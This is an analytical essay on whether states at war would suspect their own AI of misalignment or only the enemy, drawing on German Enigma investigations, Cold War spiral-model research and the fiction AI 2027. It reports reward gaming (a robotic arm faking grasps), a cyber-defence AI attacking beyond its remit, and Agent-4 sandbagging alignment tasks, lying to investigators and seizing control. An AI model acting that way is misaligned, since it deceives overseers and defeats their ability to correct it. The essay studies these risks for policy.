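# Would wartime suspicion fall on the enemy's AI or on one's own?

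## The question and the argument in brief

Armed forces and intelligence agencies are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) to analyse reports, plan operations and defend computer networks. In a war, or in an arms race that might lead to one, their governments have to decide which of these systems to trust. Governments at war vet staff, censor mail and hunt for spies, but it is less clear whether they would also be suspicious of their own AI or only of the enemy's.

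The United States and China lead AI development and are also rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between them to build AI more intelligent than people: a rival might win, the race might set off a war, and people might lose control of the AI. Officials are used to worrying about the first two from earlier arms races, but the danger of losing control of their own AI is new to them.

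### Three things a government might suspect

A government at war might suspect the enemy's AI, meaning the programs that steer its drones, break into networks or write its propaganda. It might suspect that the enemy has secretly altered one of the government's own AI systems, or that a disloyal supplier has built a fault into one. Or it might suspect its own AI of misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, though nobody has interfered with it. Suspicion of the enemy and its machines is called outward suspicion, while suspicion of one's own people, suppliers, weapons or AI is called inward, whether the worry is tampering or misalignment.

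*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts an experiment that illustrates misalignment. Developers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using the judgments of people who watched it through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked to the watchers like a grasp. It did this because its training rewarded the appearance of grasping, and no intruder was involved. *Off Target* distinguishes this from ordinary unreliability. Improving an unreliable system reduces its mistakes, but improving a system with the wrong aim may only make it pursue that aim more effectively.

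The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines misalignment broadly, as any propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. The narrower definition in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) is more useful for military purposes. Under it, an aligned system does what its commanders want and nothing against their intent, even in situations that nobody foresaw.

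*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives a hypothetical wartime case in which a cyber-defence AI interprets its job too broadly and attacks any system it classes as hostile. Suppose one of those attacks hits a neutral country's power grid. Officials could blame an enemy AI for forging the signals that provoked the attack, look for an intruder who had altered their own system, or ask whether training had given the system too broad a notion of defence. An investigator who looked only for an intruder might find nothing, clear the system and return it to service.

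Misalignment is therefore harder to suspect than tampering. A security service that checks its own AI for tampering is still looking for the enemy, as it is used to doing. But CNAS points out that misalignment can arise from training with no adversary involved, and it may get worse as systems become more capable. A state could be intensely suspicious of its own AI and still never consider whether it is misaligned.

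### The argument that suspicion would point outward

The case for expecting a state to overlook misalignment in wartime has four steps.

1. War or an arms race makes officials more watchful.
2. Their beliefs about the enemy direct that watchfulness.
3. Attention is limited, and so is the supply of people who can investigate an AI system.
4. Officials therefore examine their own AI less than they would have done without the conflict.

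Few people would dispute the opening premise. The claim about beliefs draws on Cold War scholarship about enemy images (fixed beliefs that a rival is hostile, through which officials interpret everything it does) and about the spiral model, in which each side mistakes the other's defensive arming for aggression. Writing on AI also offers some support. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says that policymakers are increasingly aware of misuse of AI and less aware of misalignment. That is roughly what we would expect if the argument is right, because misuse, unlike misalignment, has a culprit. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction because they lack concrete evidence and experience of it, and so to underestimate the risk that it escapes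 control.

CNAS reports that most of the technical talent needed for investigations in the United States works in private companies. It proposes giving outside experts security clearances in advance and keeping them on standby for a crisis, which would hardly be necessary if the government had enough investigators of its own.

Scrutiny of one's own AI falls in wartime only if its share of investigators shrinks faster than the total number of investigators grows. Suppose an agency has ten analysts working on AI in peacetime, and half of them study its own systems. When war comes, the agency expands to thirty analysts, and only a quarter of them study its own systems. The share has halved, but the number of people studying those systems has risen from five to seven or eight. The argument therefore depends on a severe and lasting shortage of investigators. Without one, it shows only that officials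 would examine the enemy's AI more than their own, which is a weaker and less worrying claim.

The same result could follow even if officials notice the risk of misalignment, because they may accept it. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) similarly assumes, but does not show, that the people fighting in wars outside the great powers see misalignment as a less severe risk than defeat. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 comes closer to direct evidence. In a line that CNAS quotes, it accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

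This attitude would do its damage in testing. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that an AI arms race exists, but warns that the perception of one could itself lead competitors to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. Until something goes wrong, it can be hard for outsiders to tell an AI that nobody examined from one that officials examined, doubted and kept anyway.

### The argument that rivalry makes a state check its own instruments

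The opposing argument also has four steps.

1. States in past rivalries have often distrusted their own instruments, including their codes and their weapons.
2. The more a war depends on an instrument, the more its failure would cost.
3. An enemy will be looking for the fault too, and will exploit it.
4. Officials therefore have more reason to examine their own AI during a conflict than before it.

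The historical premise needs cases to support it, but the other two are easier to accept. War produces deception, friction and situations that no training data covered, and CNAS argues that hidden misalignment is more likely to surface in such conditions, particularly when adversaries try to disrupt the system. It concludes that the decisive edge will go to "whoever can deploy systems they can actually rely on". On this view, a general wants an aligned AI for the same reason he or she wants a rifle that does not jam. Even *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* acknowledges that its assumption may fail, and that governments may prefer to deploy reliable systems slowly where an error could have severe military or political consequences.

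Some people go further and treat the danger of misalignment as a reason to race. Rendall and colleagues discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that a healthy lead could give the United States time to slow down and get alignment right. They doubt that Washington would use the lead that way, since the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of global dominance in AI and shown little concern for alignment. Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on the lead being large, because a government with a rival close behind has no time to spare.

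The weak point of the opposing argument is that organisations often fail to check things even when they have good reason to. Also, if states that distrusted their own instruments were always looking for enemy interference, then the argument's historical premise supports inward suspicion in general but offers little evidence that states would suspect misalignment.

That difficulty is real but may be surmountable, because the two searches overlap. CNAS notes that many of the same tools detect tampering and misalignment, and a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one. Investigators looking for spies might therefore find misalignment if they tested what the system did when it had the chance to misbehave, though they would learn nothing about its aims by asking only who had had access to it.

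### A committee decision in fiction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a work of fiction, gives the clearest picture of the choice officials would face. It follows an American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese competitor called DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, a model that does AI research better than any human. Agent-3, an older model that monitors it, detects that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to its workings, almost as if it had been trying to do them badly. Probes of its internal activity also pick up thoughts of deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Each of these findings has an innocent explanation when considered on its own.

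The company's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. The leadership hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their colleagues reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give away the American lead, unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests continuing at nearly full speed with extra safety training and closer monitoring.

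The story then splits into two endings, and in each the committee votes 6–4. In one, it votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to Agent-4, and in 2030 AI wipes out humanity. In the other ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead the committee to slow down and reassess. An investigation then exposes Agent-4, and OpenBrain shuts it down. This slows OpenBrain's research, because the replacement speeds it up only about 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

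None of this is evidence about how a real committee would vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues say in their preface that "much of this is guesswork", and they wrote both votes from roughly the same premises. The gap between the competitors is also a guess. In the same group's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), OpenBrain has two strong competitors, each only a month behind.

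In August 2027 the fictional President wonders whether the AIs are entirely on his side, and OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient. A small group of officials plans for an AI that goes rogue, but the intelligence agencies mainly fear that it would escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary, so even the suspicion of misalignment becomes partly a fear of the enemy. Agent-4, the AI under suspicion, also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, partly because the risk of Chinese infiltration is so extreme.

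### How to tell where suspicion fell

We rarely have such a full account of what everyone was thinking in real cases. An outsider can still try to establish whom or what officials investigated first, what they checked or changed, and whether they restricted use of the instrument.

The order in which officials investigate possible culprits shows whom they suspected before they had much evidence. That order has to be interpreted carefully, because sometimes the enemy is responsible. Officials who look abroad first and turn out to be right have not shown bias, and it is fair to judge their choice against what they knew when they started.

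The checks and changes officials made show what they suspected. Dropping a supplier or searching for an intruder is a response to tampering. A response to misalignment would test the system's own conduct. The exercises CNAS recommends do this by having a team play a model working against its operators, to see whether the safeguards would catch it.

Restrictions on an AI show how seriously officials took their suspicion of it, because withdrawing a system in the middle of a war means giving up a tool they may need, while voicing concern requires no such sacrifice. Continued use is weaker evidence of trust, since officials may keep using a doubtful system either because they trust it or because they have nothing to replace it with.

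In *AI 2027*, the White House has OpenBrain's employees wiretapped and catches the last Chinese spy among them before any official looks into Agent-4. Scrutiny of the model begins inside the company. In the ending where the committee votes to carry on, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and leaves it in use. In the other ending, OpenBrain restricts Agent-4 before it has proof against it. The company locks the shared memory that the copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, then questions isolated copies about the same research. The copies contradict one another because they can no longer agree on a story, and OpenBrain uses their lies as grounds for shutting the model down.

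## Cipher machines under suspicion, 1939 to 1945

Throughout the Second World War, the German armed forces sent orders through a cipher machine whose messages their enemies could often read. The Germans investigated the machine several times during the war, so the case shows what a state under great pressure did when it had reason to doubt its own equipment.

The machine was Enigma, a portable box with a keyboard and a panel of lamps. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard, which swapped some letters in pairs. It then ran through three wired wheels called rotors and back by a different path, and lit the lamp of another letter. At least one rotor turned with every keystroke, changing how the machine enciphered each letter. The receiving operator set up an identical machine in the same way, typed in the cipher text and read off the original. Secrecy therefore depended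 on the settings, or key, which included the choice and order of rotors and the letters to plug together. Operators changed these settings regularly, following printed lists. "Reading" Enigma meant working out the current settings of one network, by calculation or from captured lists, and then deciphering its messages. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* counts more than 200 networks that the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park had broken by 1945, many of them only irregularly.

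### The Polish evidence

The Germans had their first warning within weeks of the outbreak of war in 1939, when they conquered Poland and found deciphered copies of their own messages among captured papers. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a once-secret history that the US National Security Agency released in 2007, reconstructs the inquiry, largely from post-war interrogations of German codebreakers. The Germans called the affair Fall Wicher, the Wicher case, after the Polish cover name for the work on Enigma. They learned that the cipher bureau in Warsaw had kept one section under extraordinary security and had paid two mathematics students from Posen suspiciously well. Captured Polish staff said that they had broken Enigma, but the interrogators never found out how. The young mathematicians who could have told them had escaped.

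Some of the Germans had a more comfortable explanation, that careless operators were at fault. If operators send several messages on identical settings, a codebreaker can compare them and recover some text without solving the machine.

The army still asked its new signals-security section to study Enigma. According to *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019), three recruits with apparently no experience of codes, two of them from insurance companies, soon found a serious flaw. At the start of each message the operator chose a three-letter starting position for the rotors and enciphered it twice in a row, producing six letters. The first and fourth stood for the same original letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. An enemy with enough messages could use those links to work back towards the settings. The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski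 had noticed this eight years earlier. The section forced a change, and in the first months of 1940 (accounts disagree on the date) the army began enciphering the position only once. The number of plugboard pairs also rose from six to ten.

The German army checked its own cipher machine early in the war and made a change that hurt the codebreakers. But the Germans doubted that the Poles had exploited the flaw, because doing so would have taken a long run on punched-card equipment or a special machine, which the Poles had in fact built. The change was not applied everywhere. The air force kept the old procedure on one cipher until June 1940, and the navy kept it in several cases until mid-1944. The army officer who held the Polish papers was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner, the chief codebreaker of the armed forces high command, and never let him see them. Meyer thinks the army probably never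 told the navy about the decrypts.

After France fell in 1940, the Germans searched there for further evidence. They found no sign that Enigma had been broken, but they discovered that a man in their high command, whom they never identified, had sold the French the keys to a different cipher in the early 1930s. For the rest of the war, anyone in Berlin who preferred to blame treason for a suspected leak could cite a real case.

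### Dönitz's doubts in 1941

Admiral Karl Dönitz directed his U-boats by radio, so he had much to lose if the enemy was listening. He first worried about his ciphers in April 1941, which was too early according to a Naval Submarine League digest of an article by the historian Timothy Mulligan. In May the British seized an Enigma from U-110, and by September they were deciphering U-boat messages about 41 hours after transmission. Convoys began to evade Dönitz's patrol lines. When he raised the matter, the Naval War Staff told him on 19 September that "a penetration of our cipher does not come into question". It began a full investigation only after giving him this answer.

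Nine days later Dönitz learned that a British submarine had surprised two U-boats at a remote refuelling point off the Cape Verde Islands. He told the staff that either the enemy had the ciphers or someone was committing treason. Its report of 24 October dealt with four suspicious cases:

- An intercepted British message placed U-boats in southern waters while they were still on their way there. The staff noted that the boats had used their radios west of Spain and that one had sunk a tanker, so direction-finding and sightings could explain it.
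- A lone submarine at the refuelling point did not look like a trap, and was more likely scouting.
- The British had captured a supply ship and a U-boat, but the crews had had time to destroy the most important code books.
- British shipping orders seemed to reflect knowledge of German patrols, which the staff put down to air reconnaissance, sightings, direction-finding and good staff work.

Each of these explanations was plausible, like the innocent explanations for Agent-4's behaviour in *AI 2027*. The staff's mistake was to weigh the cases separately. Suppose that each had a one in three chance of happening without a broken cipher. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 81, while a broken cipher would make all four likely. They were not fully independent, because good direction-finding would help to explain more than one, so the real odds favoured a broken cipher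 less strongly. Still, the staff needed to compare how likely all the cases were together with and without a broken cipher, and to include October, when all 15 Allied convoys evaded the patrol lines. They put what was probably an ambush down to bad luck, whereas suspicious officials often make the opposite error and see an enemy plan behind an accident.

As a result of the inquiry, the staff restricted Triton, the new U-boat cipher, to eight commands and six flotillas, because they thought too many commands had access to it. Although the navy believed its cipher was sound, in February 1942 it also gave the U-boats a fourth rotor, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages again until December.

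### The crisis of 1943

Dönitz became suspicious of the cipher again in February 1943, but the staff again judged it secure and turned to Allied radar. In March his boats did so well against the convoys that he felt sure his communications were secure. In May he lost so many boats that he withdrew most of the rest from the North Atlantic, but he continued to blame radar.

Between 3 and 11 August, Allied forces turned up at every U-boat meeting at sea. On 10 August German military intelligence received a message through Switzerland that the Allies had been deciphering orders to U-boats for several months. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department of the Navy*, a 2014 blog post that reproduces the message, describes the source as a Swiss-American in a high position in the US Navy Department, but leaves open whether this person was a German agent or someone who had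 talked to the Swiss. Meyer reports that German intelligence considered the source its best in Washington.

The navy's cipher-security staff replied to this warning that continuous reading of its messages was out of the question, though the enemy might have recovered cipher material from a sunken U-boat. They therefore ordered an emergency change of settings under the keyword "Andromeda". Each holder of a machine opened a sealed envelope, found a word inside and used its letters to shift the rotor and plugboard settings on the printed list. An Allied study calculated that an enemy who had captured the list and understood the procedure would have to try 8 rotor orders and 26 plugboard arrangements, compared with 336 and about 140 trillion for an unknown key. The procedure offered very little protection against an enemy who could calculate each new key without a list.

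On 13 August U-boat headquarters took a more drastic step with Metox, a receiver that warned crews of enemy radar. A radio order in *Enclosure to the Kriegstagebuch of "U-230"*, part of a U-boat's war diary, forbids all use of the receiver because the Allies might be homing in on its radiation. The navy was evidently willing to suspect its own equipment and even to give it up in the middle of a campaign. But U-boats could still go to sea without Metox, while Dönitz needed a cipher he trusted to gather them against a convoy. The navy left the question of Enigma's security unresolved and blamed radar and treason.

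The Allies had worked hard to make such explanations believable. As Ratcliff describes, commanders could act on a decrypt only if a second source, such as a direction-finding fix or a prisoner's statement, could serve as a cover story. Losses alone were also ambiguous. The Allies sank nine of the twelve U-boat tankers at the front that summer, but the historian Clay Blair, quoted in *WWII Myths* (2012), calls it a myth that decrypts were responsible. The run of meetings in August was much better evidence than the sinkings. The navy eventually conceded that the enemy had almost certainly read the U-boat ciphers for a short time in 1943, but it insisted that this was possible only with captured or betrayed material.

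### What the later precautions show

Historians disagree about how much the Germans suspected. Ratcliff describes intelligence officers who missed many clues because of wishful thinking. One former head of German naval codebreaking still maintained in 1970 that the Allies could not have read Enigma regularly. Meyer thinks such post-war statements are misleading, and that from 1943 the Germans acted as if they knew of a large mechanised effort to break Enigma.

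A good deal of evidence supports Meyer. Late in 1942 the air force's chief signal officer banned sending operational orders by radio. After Allied forces sank the tanker *Brake* at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean in March 1944, the navy introduced special settings for each U-boat. The Germans also divided their messages among many more keys, so that one captured list would expose less, and sent the orders for the Ardennes offensive of 1944 by courier. Meyer accepts that these measures made the codebreakers' work much harder.

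The German army was more suspicious than the navy. In 1944 its codebreakers studied how a treacherous cipher clerk might help the enemy. They found that he could give away the day's key by choosing five message settings agreed in advance, and that even careful checking would miss it. They also judged the navy's Enigma procedures "totally inadequate from the point of view of security". In this case the search for a traitor did uncover a technical weakness, because the investigators studied the cipher itself.

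The navy made a similar discovery later that year. It asked a lieutenant named Hans-Joachim Frowein, who knew nothing about Enigma, to study the machine's security. Within six months he had found a way to break the naval version by correctly guessing 25 letters of a message. The navy gave him a medal and ordered changes to the rotors, but the changes came too late to matter.

But most of these precautions would also make sense to someone who feared only spies and stolen key lists. Decisions about replacing parts of the machine are better evidence of whether officials doubted Enigma itself. A new rotor with adjustable notches, which would have made the rotors' movement less predictable, was ready for production in February 1943. Officials put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure, and the factory had not finished the order when the war ended. The Germans grew more and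 more suspicious but did not get much better at identifying the cause. Meyer himself concludes that they apparently never discovered the truth, since they never made the simple changes that would have shut the Allies out.

### Who judged the machine

Some of the people who judged the machine's security had a personal stake in the answer. Fenner had worked with the manufacturer's engineer on the plugboard between 1926 and 1932. Even after the war, he would not state as fact that the Poles had succeeded, and thought it more likely that they had occasionally benefited from operators' mistakes.

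Being new to the work does not fully explain who noticed the machines' weaknesses, although the three recruits of 1939 and Frowein were all newcomers. Weierud and Zabell mention another newcomer, Gisbert Hasenjaeger, who reviewed the army's Enigma and by his own admission missed one of its major weaknesses. Fritz Menzer, by contrast, had worked on German ciphers for years and kept proposing improvements.

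More generally, the reviewers did not see how people used the machine. Walter Fricke, an astronomer who worked on army ciphers, told his interrogators that he and his colleagues had always wanted to attack German messages as if they were foreign ones, but never got the chance. The reviewers assessed Enigma as if its operators followed instructions. In practice, operators used stock phrases and repeated messages word for word in different keys, and the codebreakers at Bletchley Park exploited these habits. Warnings were also poorly received. When German codebreakers reported in 1942 that all the army's hand ciphers were solvable, the communications staff replied that Germany had won all its battles with them.

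The Germans also underestimated how much effort an enemy would make. They were sure an attack on Enigma would need a huge amount of punched-card machinery. When an Allied prisoner in North Africa told them that the British and Americans had a very large joint "park" of such machines, evidently a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, they did not follow it up.

### Why nobody suspected Tunny

The Germans had far more confidence in the cipher teleprinter they used for high-level messages, which the British called Tunny. The British were reading it too, and late in the war they deciphered almost ten million letters of its traffic in a month.

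The Germans had tested Tunny's security. In 1937 two of their experts found they could solve a message from an early model within two days, so the designers made some of the wheels move irregularly. Later studies revealed more weaknesses, but not all of them. Once Tunny was in service, the Germans had no hint that anyone was reading it. The Allies did not capture a Tunny machine until after Germany's surrender. They usually produced the decrypts about a week late, so they rarely used them in a battle where the enemy might notice. Meyer estimates that probably fewer than 100 people knew what the work produced, whereas thousands knew something about Enigma.

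The Germans treated another cipher teleprinter, Sturgeon, differently. Soon after the enemy captured one in North Africa, they forbade its use for secret messages and warned that the enemy might decipher them, although the British found Sturgeon much harder to break than Tunny. Meyer infers that German suspicion depended much more on news that the enemy had captured a machine than on skilled analysis of its weaknesses. Late in the war, a general in charge of cipher security was recommending couriers or cipher teleprinters for the most secret material, so Germans who distrusted Enigma might send an important message by Tunny instead.

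### The British cipher

Kahn's *Why Germany Lost the Code War* notes that the Germans also read Royal Navy codes until about 1943, including Naval Cypher No. 3, which the Allies used to control convoys. After heavy convoy losses in March 1943, the Allies examined the cipher, correctly concluded that the Germans were reading it, and replaced it in June. That spring, Dönitz was investigating radar. Both navies had suffered badly and considered their own ciphers as a possible cause, but only the Allies withdrew theirs.

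Ratcliff attributes the difference to organisation, arguing that the mainly civilian British staff constantly challenged their own security as well as the enemy's. The Naval Submarine League's digest draws the same contrast in outcomes, but neither it nor Meyer sets out the evidence that persuaded the Admiralty. By late March 1943 the Allies were again reading U-boat messages with little interruption, and German orders based on decrypted convoy messages could have revealed that the convoy cipher was broken. If so, the Admiralty had a kind of proof that the German navy lacked, and its decision is weaker evidence that it was willing to doubt itself.

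Other Allied cases suggest that proof of this sort mattered a great deal. Meyer describes the Royal Navy as reluctant to change its codes, and thinks people generally adopt a completely new system only after a shock. The British army changed its ciphers after capturing a German listening unit in North Africa in 1942. The Americans gave their attaché in Cairo a cipher machine after discovering that Rommel had been profiting from his messages. Without such proof, the Allies could be as stubborn as the Germans. When the Germans took over a British network of agents in the Netherlands, a cryptographer in the British organisation warned of clear signs that something was wrong. His superiors ignored him, and the Germans arrested more than 50 agents.

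Changing the cipher system was also easier for the British. Naval Cypher No. 3 consisted of a code book and tables of numbers, and they could print and distribute new ones. The Germans had built probably more than 30,000 standard Enigmas, so even a modest change meant altering thousands of machines during a war.

### Where the comparison with AI stops

Enigma had weaknesses that an enemy exploited, but it had no aims of its own. The main explanations the Germans considered, including the correct one, all involved the enemy. The case therefore shows the Germans suspecting their own side, but not suspecting a machine of being misaligned.

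The evidence that alarmed the Germans, and at least some of the evidence that moved the Allies, came from the enemy, through captured papers, an informant in Washington and a listening unit in the desert. But if an AI became misaligned in training, the enemy might have no record of it.

Enigma also worked the same way whether or not anyone was examining it, so Frowein could find its weakness at a desk. An AI system with its own aims might behave differently under examination, as Agent-4 seems to do in *AI 2027*. Officials who tested such a system only in an office, as the Germans tested Enigma, could miss how it behaved in the field even if they understood its design perfectly.

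## Enemy images and the spiral model, 1950s to 1990s

The German navy blamed suspicious events at sea on spies, radar and bad luck when its own cipher was at fault. During the Cold War, political scientists and psychologists tried to work out why officials in a rivalry favor such explanations. They studied how one government interprets another, mostly with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. Their work is the main academic support for the claim that a watchful state would suspect the enemy's AI rather than its own, but it covers less than it first appears to.

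### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to protect itself. A state that fears attack acquires weapons. Its neighbours cannot be sure the weapons are only for defence, so they feel less safe and acquire weapons too. Although nobody wanted a conflict, the state that armed first may end up in more danger than before. But staying unarmed might also have been dangerous.

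The British historian Herbert Butterfield called the state of mind that goes with this "Hobbesian fear". *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) quotes a passage in which Butterfield says that people feel their own fear of a rival vividly but cannot understand why the rival should be nervous, since "you know that you yourself mean him no harm". The rival cannot see inside your mind, so he never has the same assurance.

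### Two states in a spiral

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, set out the spiral model at length in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Poast explains in *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"* (2021) that Jervis contrasted it with the view that arming keeps the peace. In the spiral model, preparations for war can look menacing and may provoke the war that officials hoped to prevent.

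The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson used equations to model arms races. In a simplified version, Northland and Southland have 50 missiles each and neither wants a war. Each government decides that it needs 20 missiles, plus eight for every ten that the other side has. Both have 60 a year later, then 68, then 74, and the totals level off at 100. If each government instead wants 20 missiles plus eleven for every ten on the other side, the totals climb to 75, 103 and 133 and never level off. According to Poast, Richardson thought the equations described what people "would do if they did not stop to think".

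The spiral model adds a mistake about motives to this arithmetic, which so far involves no misunderstanding. Northland's officials know that they bought their missiles for defence, and they assume that Southland's officials know it too. When Southland buys missiles in reply, they therefore rule out fear as the reason and conclude that Southland is preparing to attack. Southland's officials reason the same way about Northland. Each round of buying then adds apparent evidence of hostility as well as missiles. If Northland's officials had realised that they had frightened Southland, they might have tried to reassure it.

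In *Three Types of Spirals*, the political scientist Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral. He defines one as any conflict process that feeds on itself. In one of his three types, which comes from the security dilemma, a state takes measures for its own security knowing that they will also threaten others. So two rivals could become steadily more suspicious of each other without either having misread the other's motives.

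### Accidents that look like plans

A chapter of Jervis's book describes how officials tend to see other governments as more centralised than they are. Officials know from daily experience that their own government's policies come out of bargaining, misunderstandings and subordinates who ignore instructions. They see only the results of a foreign government's work, so they look for a single rational plan behind them. Jervis notes that people make the same mistake about domestic opponents, as when Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to think the other party more disciplined. He adds that Soviet leaders seemed to believe that nothing was accidental.

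Another chapter covers people's tendency to overestimate how much others' actions are aimed at them. *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), a chapter of a book on intelligence analysis from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, draws heavily on that chapter. Officials often infer a foreign government's goals from the effects of its actions, and they know the effects on themselves best. They therefore tend to see an action that hurts them as deliberate hostility, even when it was a side effect of a decision that had little to do with them.

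Together, these habits can lead officials to mistake an accident for an enemy plan. Suppose a Southland patrol boat strays into Northland's waters because its navigator misread a chart. Northland's officials think Southland is tightly run, so they assume the boat had orders. Since it entered their waters, they assume the orders concerned them. They don't know the navigator made a mistake, and may never consider the possibility.

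People also find patterns where there are none. During the Second World War, Londoners developed theories about where German bombs fell and used these theories to decide where to live and when to take shelter. Later analysis found that the pattern of hits was close to random. In an experiment described by the Center for the Study of Intelligence, nurses looked at 100 cards, each representing a patient, and judged whether a certain symptom was related to a certain disease. The two appeared together on about a quarter of the cards. Of the 19 nurses who saw one set, 18 thought the two were related, although there was no correlation. More than half had considered only the cards that showed both. An official investigating a series of radar failures could make the same mistake by counting the failures that coincided with enemy activity and forgetting those on quiet days.

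Not everyone makes these mistakes. The Center thinks most intelligence analysts are not especially prone to conspiracy theories, although they come across more real plots than most people do.

These chapters also concern the behaviour of other governments. Everyone can see whose patrol boat has crossed a border, but when a radar fails at home, a habit of overestimating enemy planning can affect the explanation only if somebody already suspects that the enemy was involved. Jervis's findings give some reason to expect that suspicion, but they do not directly show that officials would blame an enemy for the failure of their own equipment.

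### The mirror image and John Foster Dulles

Other researchers studied how each side pictured its enemy. Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who spoke Russian, visited the Soviet Union in 1960 and talked to the people he met. They described the United States much as Americans described the Soviet Union, as an aggressor whose government deceived its own people and could not be trusted. He called this the mirror image. The idea was promising but not firmly established, because his evidence came from informal conversations, often with people who had reason to be careful about what they told an American.

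Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, examined the beliefs of John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959, by analysing what he had said about the Soviet Union. Holsti started from the idea that decision-makers act on their image of a situation, which may be inaccurate. He quoted the economist Kenneth Boulding's summary of how nations see themselves: "the enemy is all bad, one's own nation is of spotless virtue". When Dulles thought that Soviet policy had become less hostile, he tended to attribute this to Soviet weakness or failure, and his general opinion of the Soviet Union stayed much the same.

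An image like this is very hard to disprove, because hostile acts confirm it and friendly acts count as signs of weakness. However, Holsti relied largely on public statements, and Jervis points out that leaders may express fewer doubts than they have because they need to appear decisive.

### Experiments on enemy images

In a study published in 1965, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested whether ordinary Americans had a double standard. He asked university students for their opinion of similar or identical acts by the United States and the Soviet Union, and they judged the American ones more favourably. Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, followed this up with 320 first-year students and 50 acts that both countries had recently carried out. They used factor analysis, which groups items that people answer in similar ways. The main group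 for both countries consisted of warlike or hostile acts, but the three smaller groups had little in common between the two countries. The students apparently sorted the same acts differently depending on which country was responsible.

*U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* updated Oskamp's work and repeated it with American and French-Canadian students. Both groups showed a double standard, so people can judge two countries unequally without being citizens of either.

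For *Ingroup Biases and the U.S.-Soviet Conflict*, Burn and Oskamp (1989) surveyed adults at an American community college. The respondents interpreted both governments' actions in ways that preserved their good opinion of the United States and their bad opinion of the Soviet Union. Those who interpreted Soviet actions more negatively were also more likely to support higher defence spending and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence plan. Many saw the Soviet leaders as evil and the Soviet people as under their control. But this survey cannot show whether suspicion of the Soviet Union led people to support more arms or the reverse.

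The same issue of the *Journal of Social Issues* included two related studies. Silverstein and Flamenbaum reported biases in how people perceive and think about enemies' actions. Sande and colleagues asked students to explain acts by one country or the other, and found that Americans tended to credit their own country with better motives.

*Images and policy preferences* (1997) offers better evidence about cause and effect. Before a simulated international conflict, prompts led some participants to see their relationship with the other side as hostile. Those participants had more negative attitudes towards their opponents and chose more aggressive policies. Because the experiment created the difference in how participants saw the relationship, their earlier political opinions are a less likely explanation for the results.

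Herrmann, Voss and colleagues (1997), in *Images in International Relations*, examined four images that a person might have of another country: enemy, ally, colony and "degenerate". They tested whether the parts of each image went together, whether the image affected how people interpreted new information, and whether it influenced the policies they chose. The parts of three of the images went together, even among people with little experience of analysing foreign affairs. For the enemy image, people's feelings and beliefs together predicted which policies they chose.

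These experiments are fairly good evidence that hostile images affect how people interpret a rival's behaviour and how they want to respond. It is less certain how far the results apply to governments. Many of the participants were students, and Jervis warned in 1968 that because states are not individuals, psychological findings apply to organisations "only with great care". The participants were also judging the acts of countries and did not have to explain why one of their own side's machines had done something unexpected.

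### Harmless, reliable and obedient

In the spiral model, each side believes only that its own weapons are harmless to others, because it does not intend to attack anyone. It may still doubt that they will work as designed or do only what their commanders want, so we cannot infer from the model that it would trust them.

A Northland general can be certain that Northland would never start a war and still suspect that half its missiles would fail to launch. Such doubts may even make the spiral worse, because a general who wants 100 working missiles and expects half to fail will ask for 200, and Southland will see a force of 200 missiles.

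Butterfield's explanation of the fear also makes it hard to extend the argument to machines. He thought people are sure of their own harmlessness because they know their own intentions, while their rivals have to guess. Officials know what they want their AI to do, but they do not know its aims as they know their own, and may have to guess them from its behaviour, much as the enemy would.

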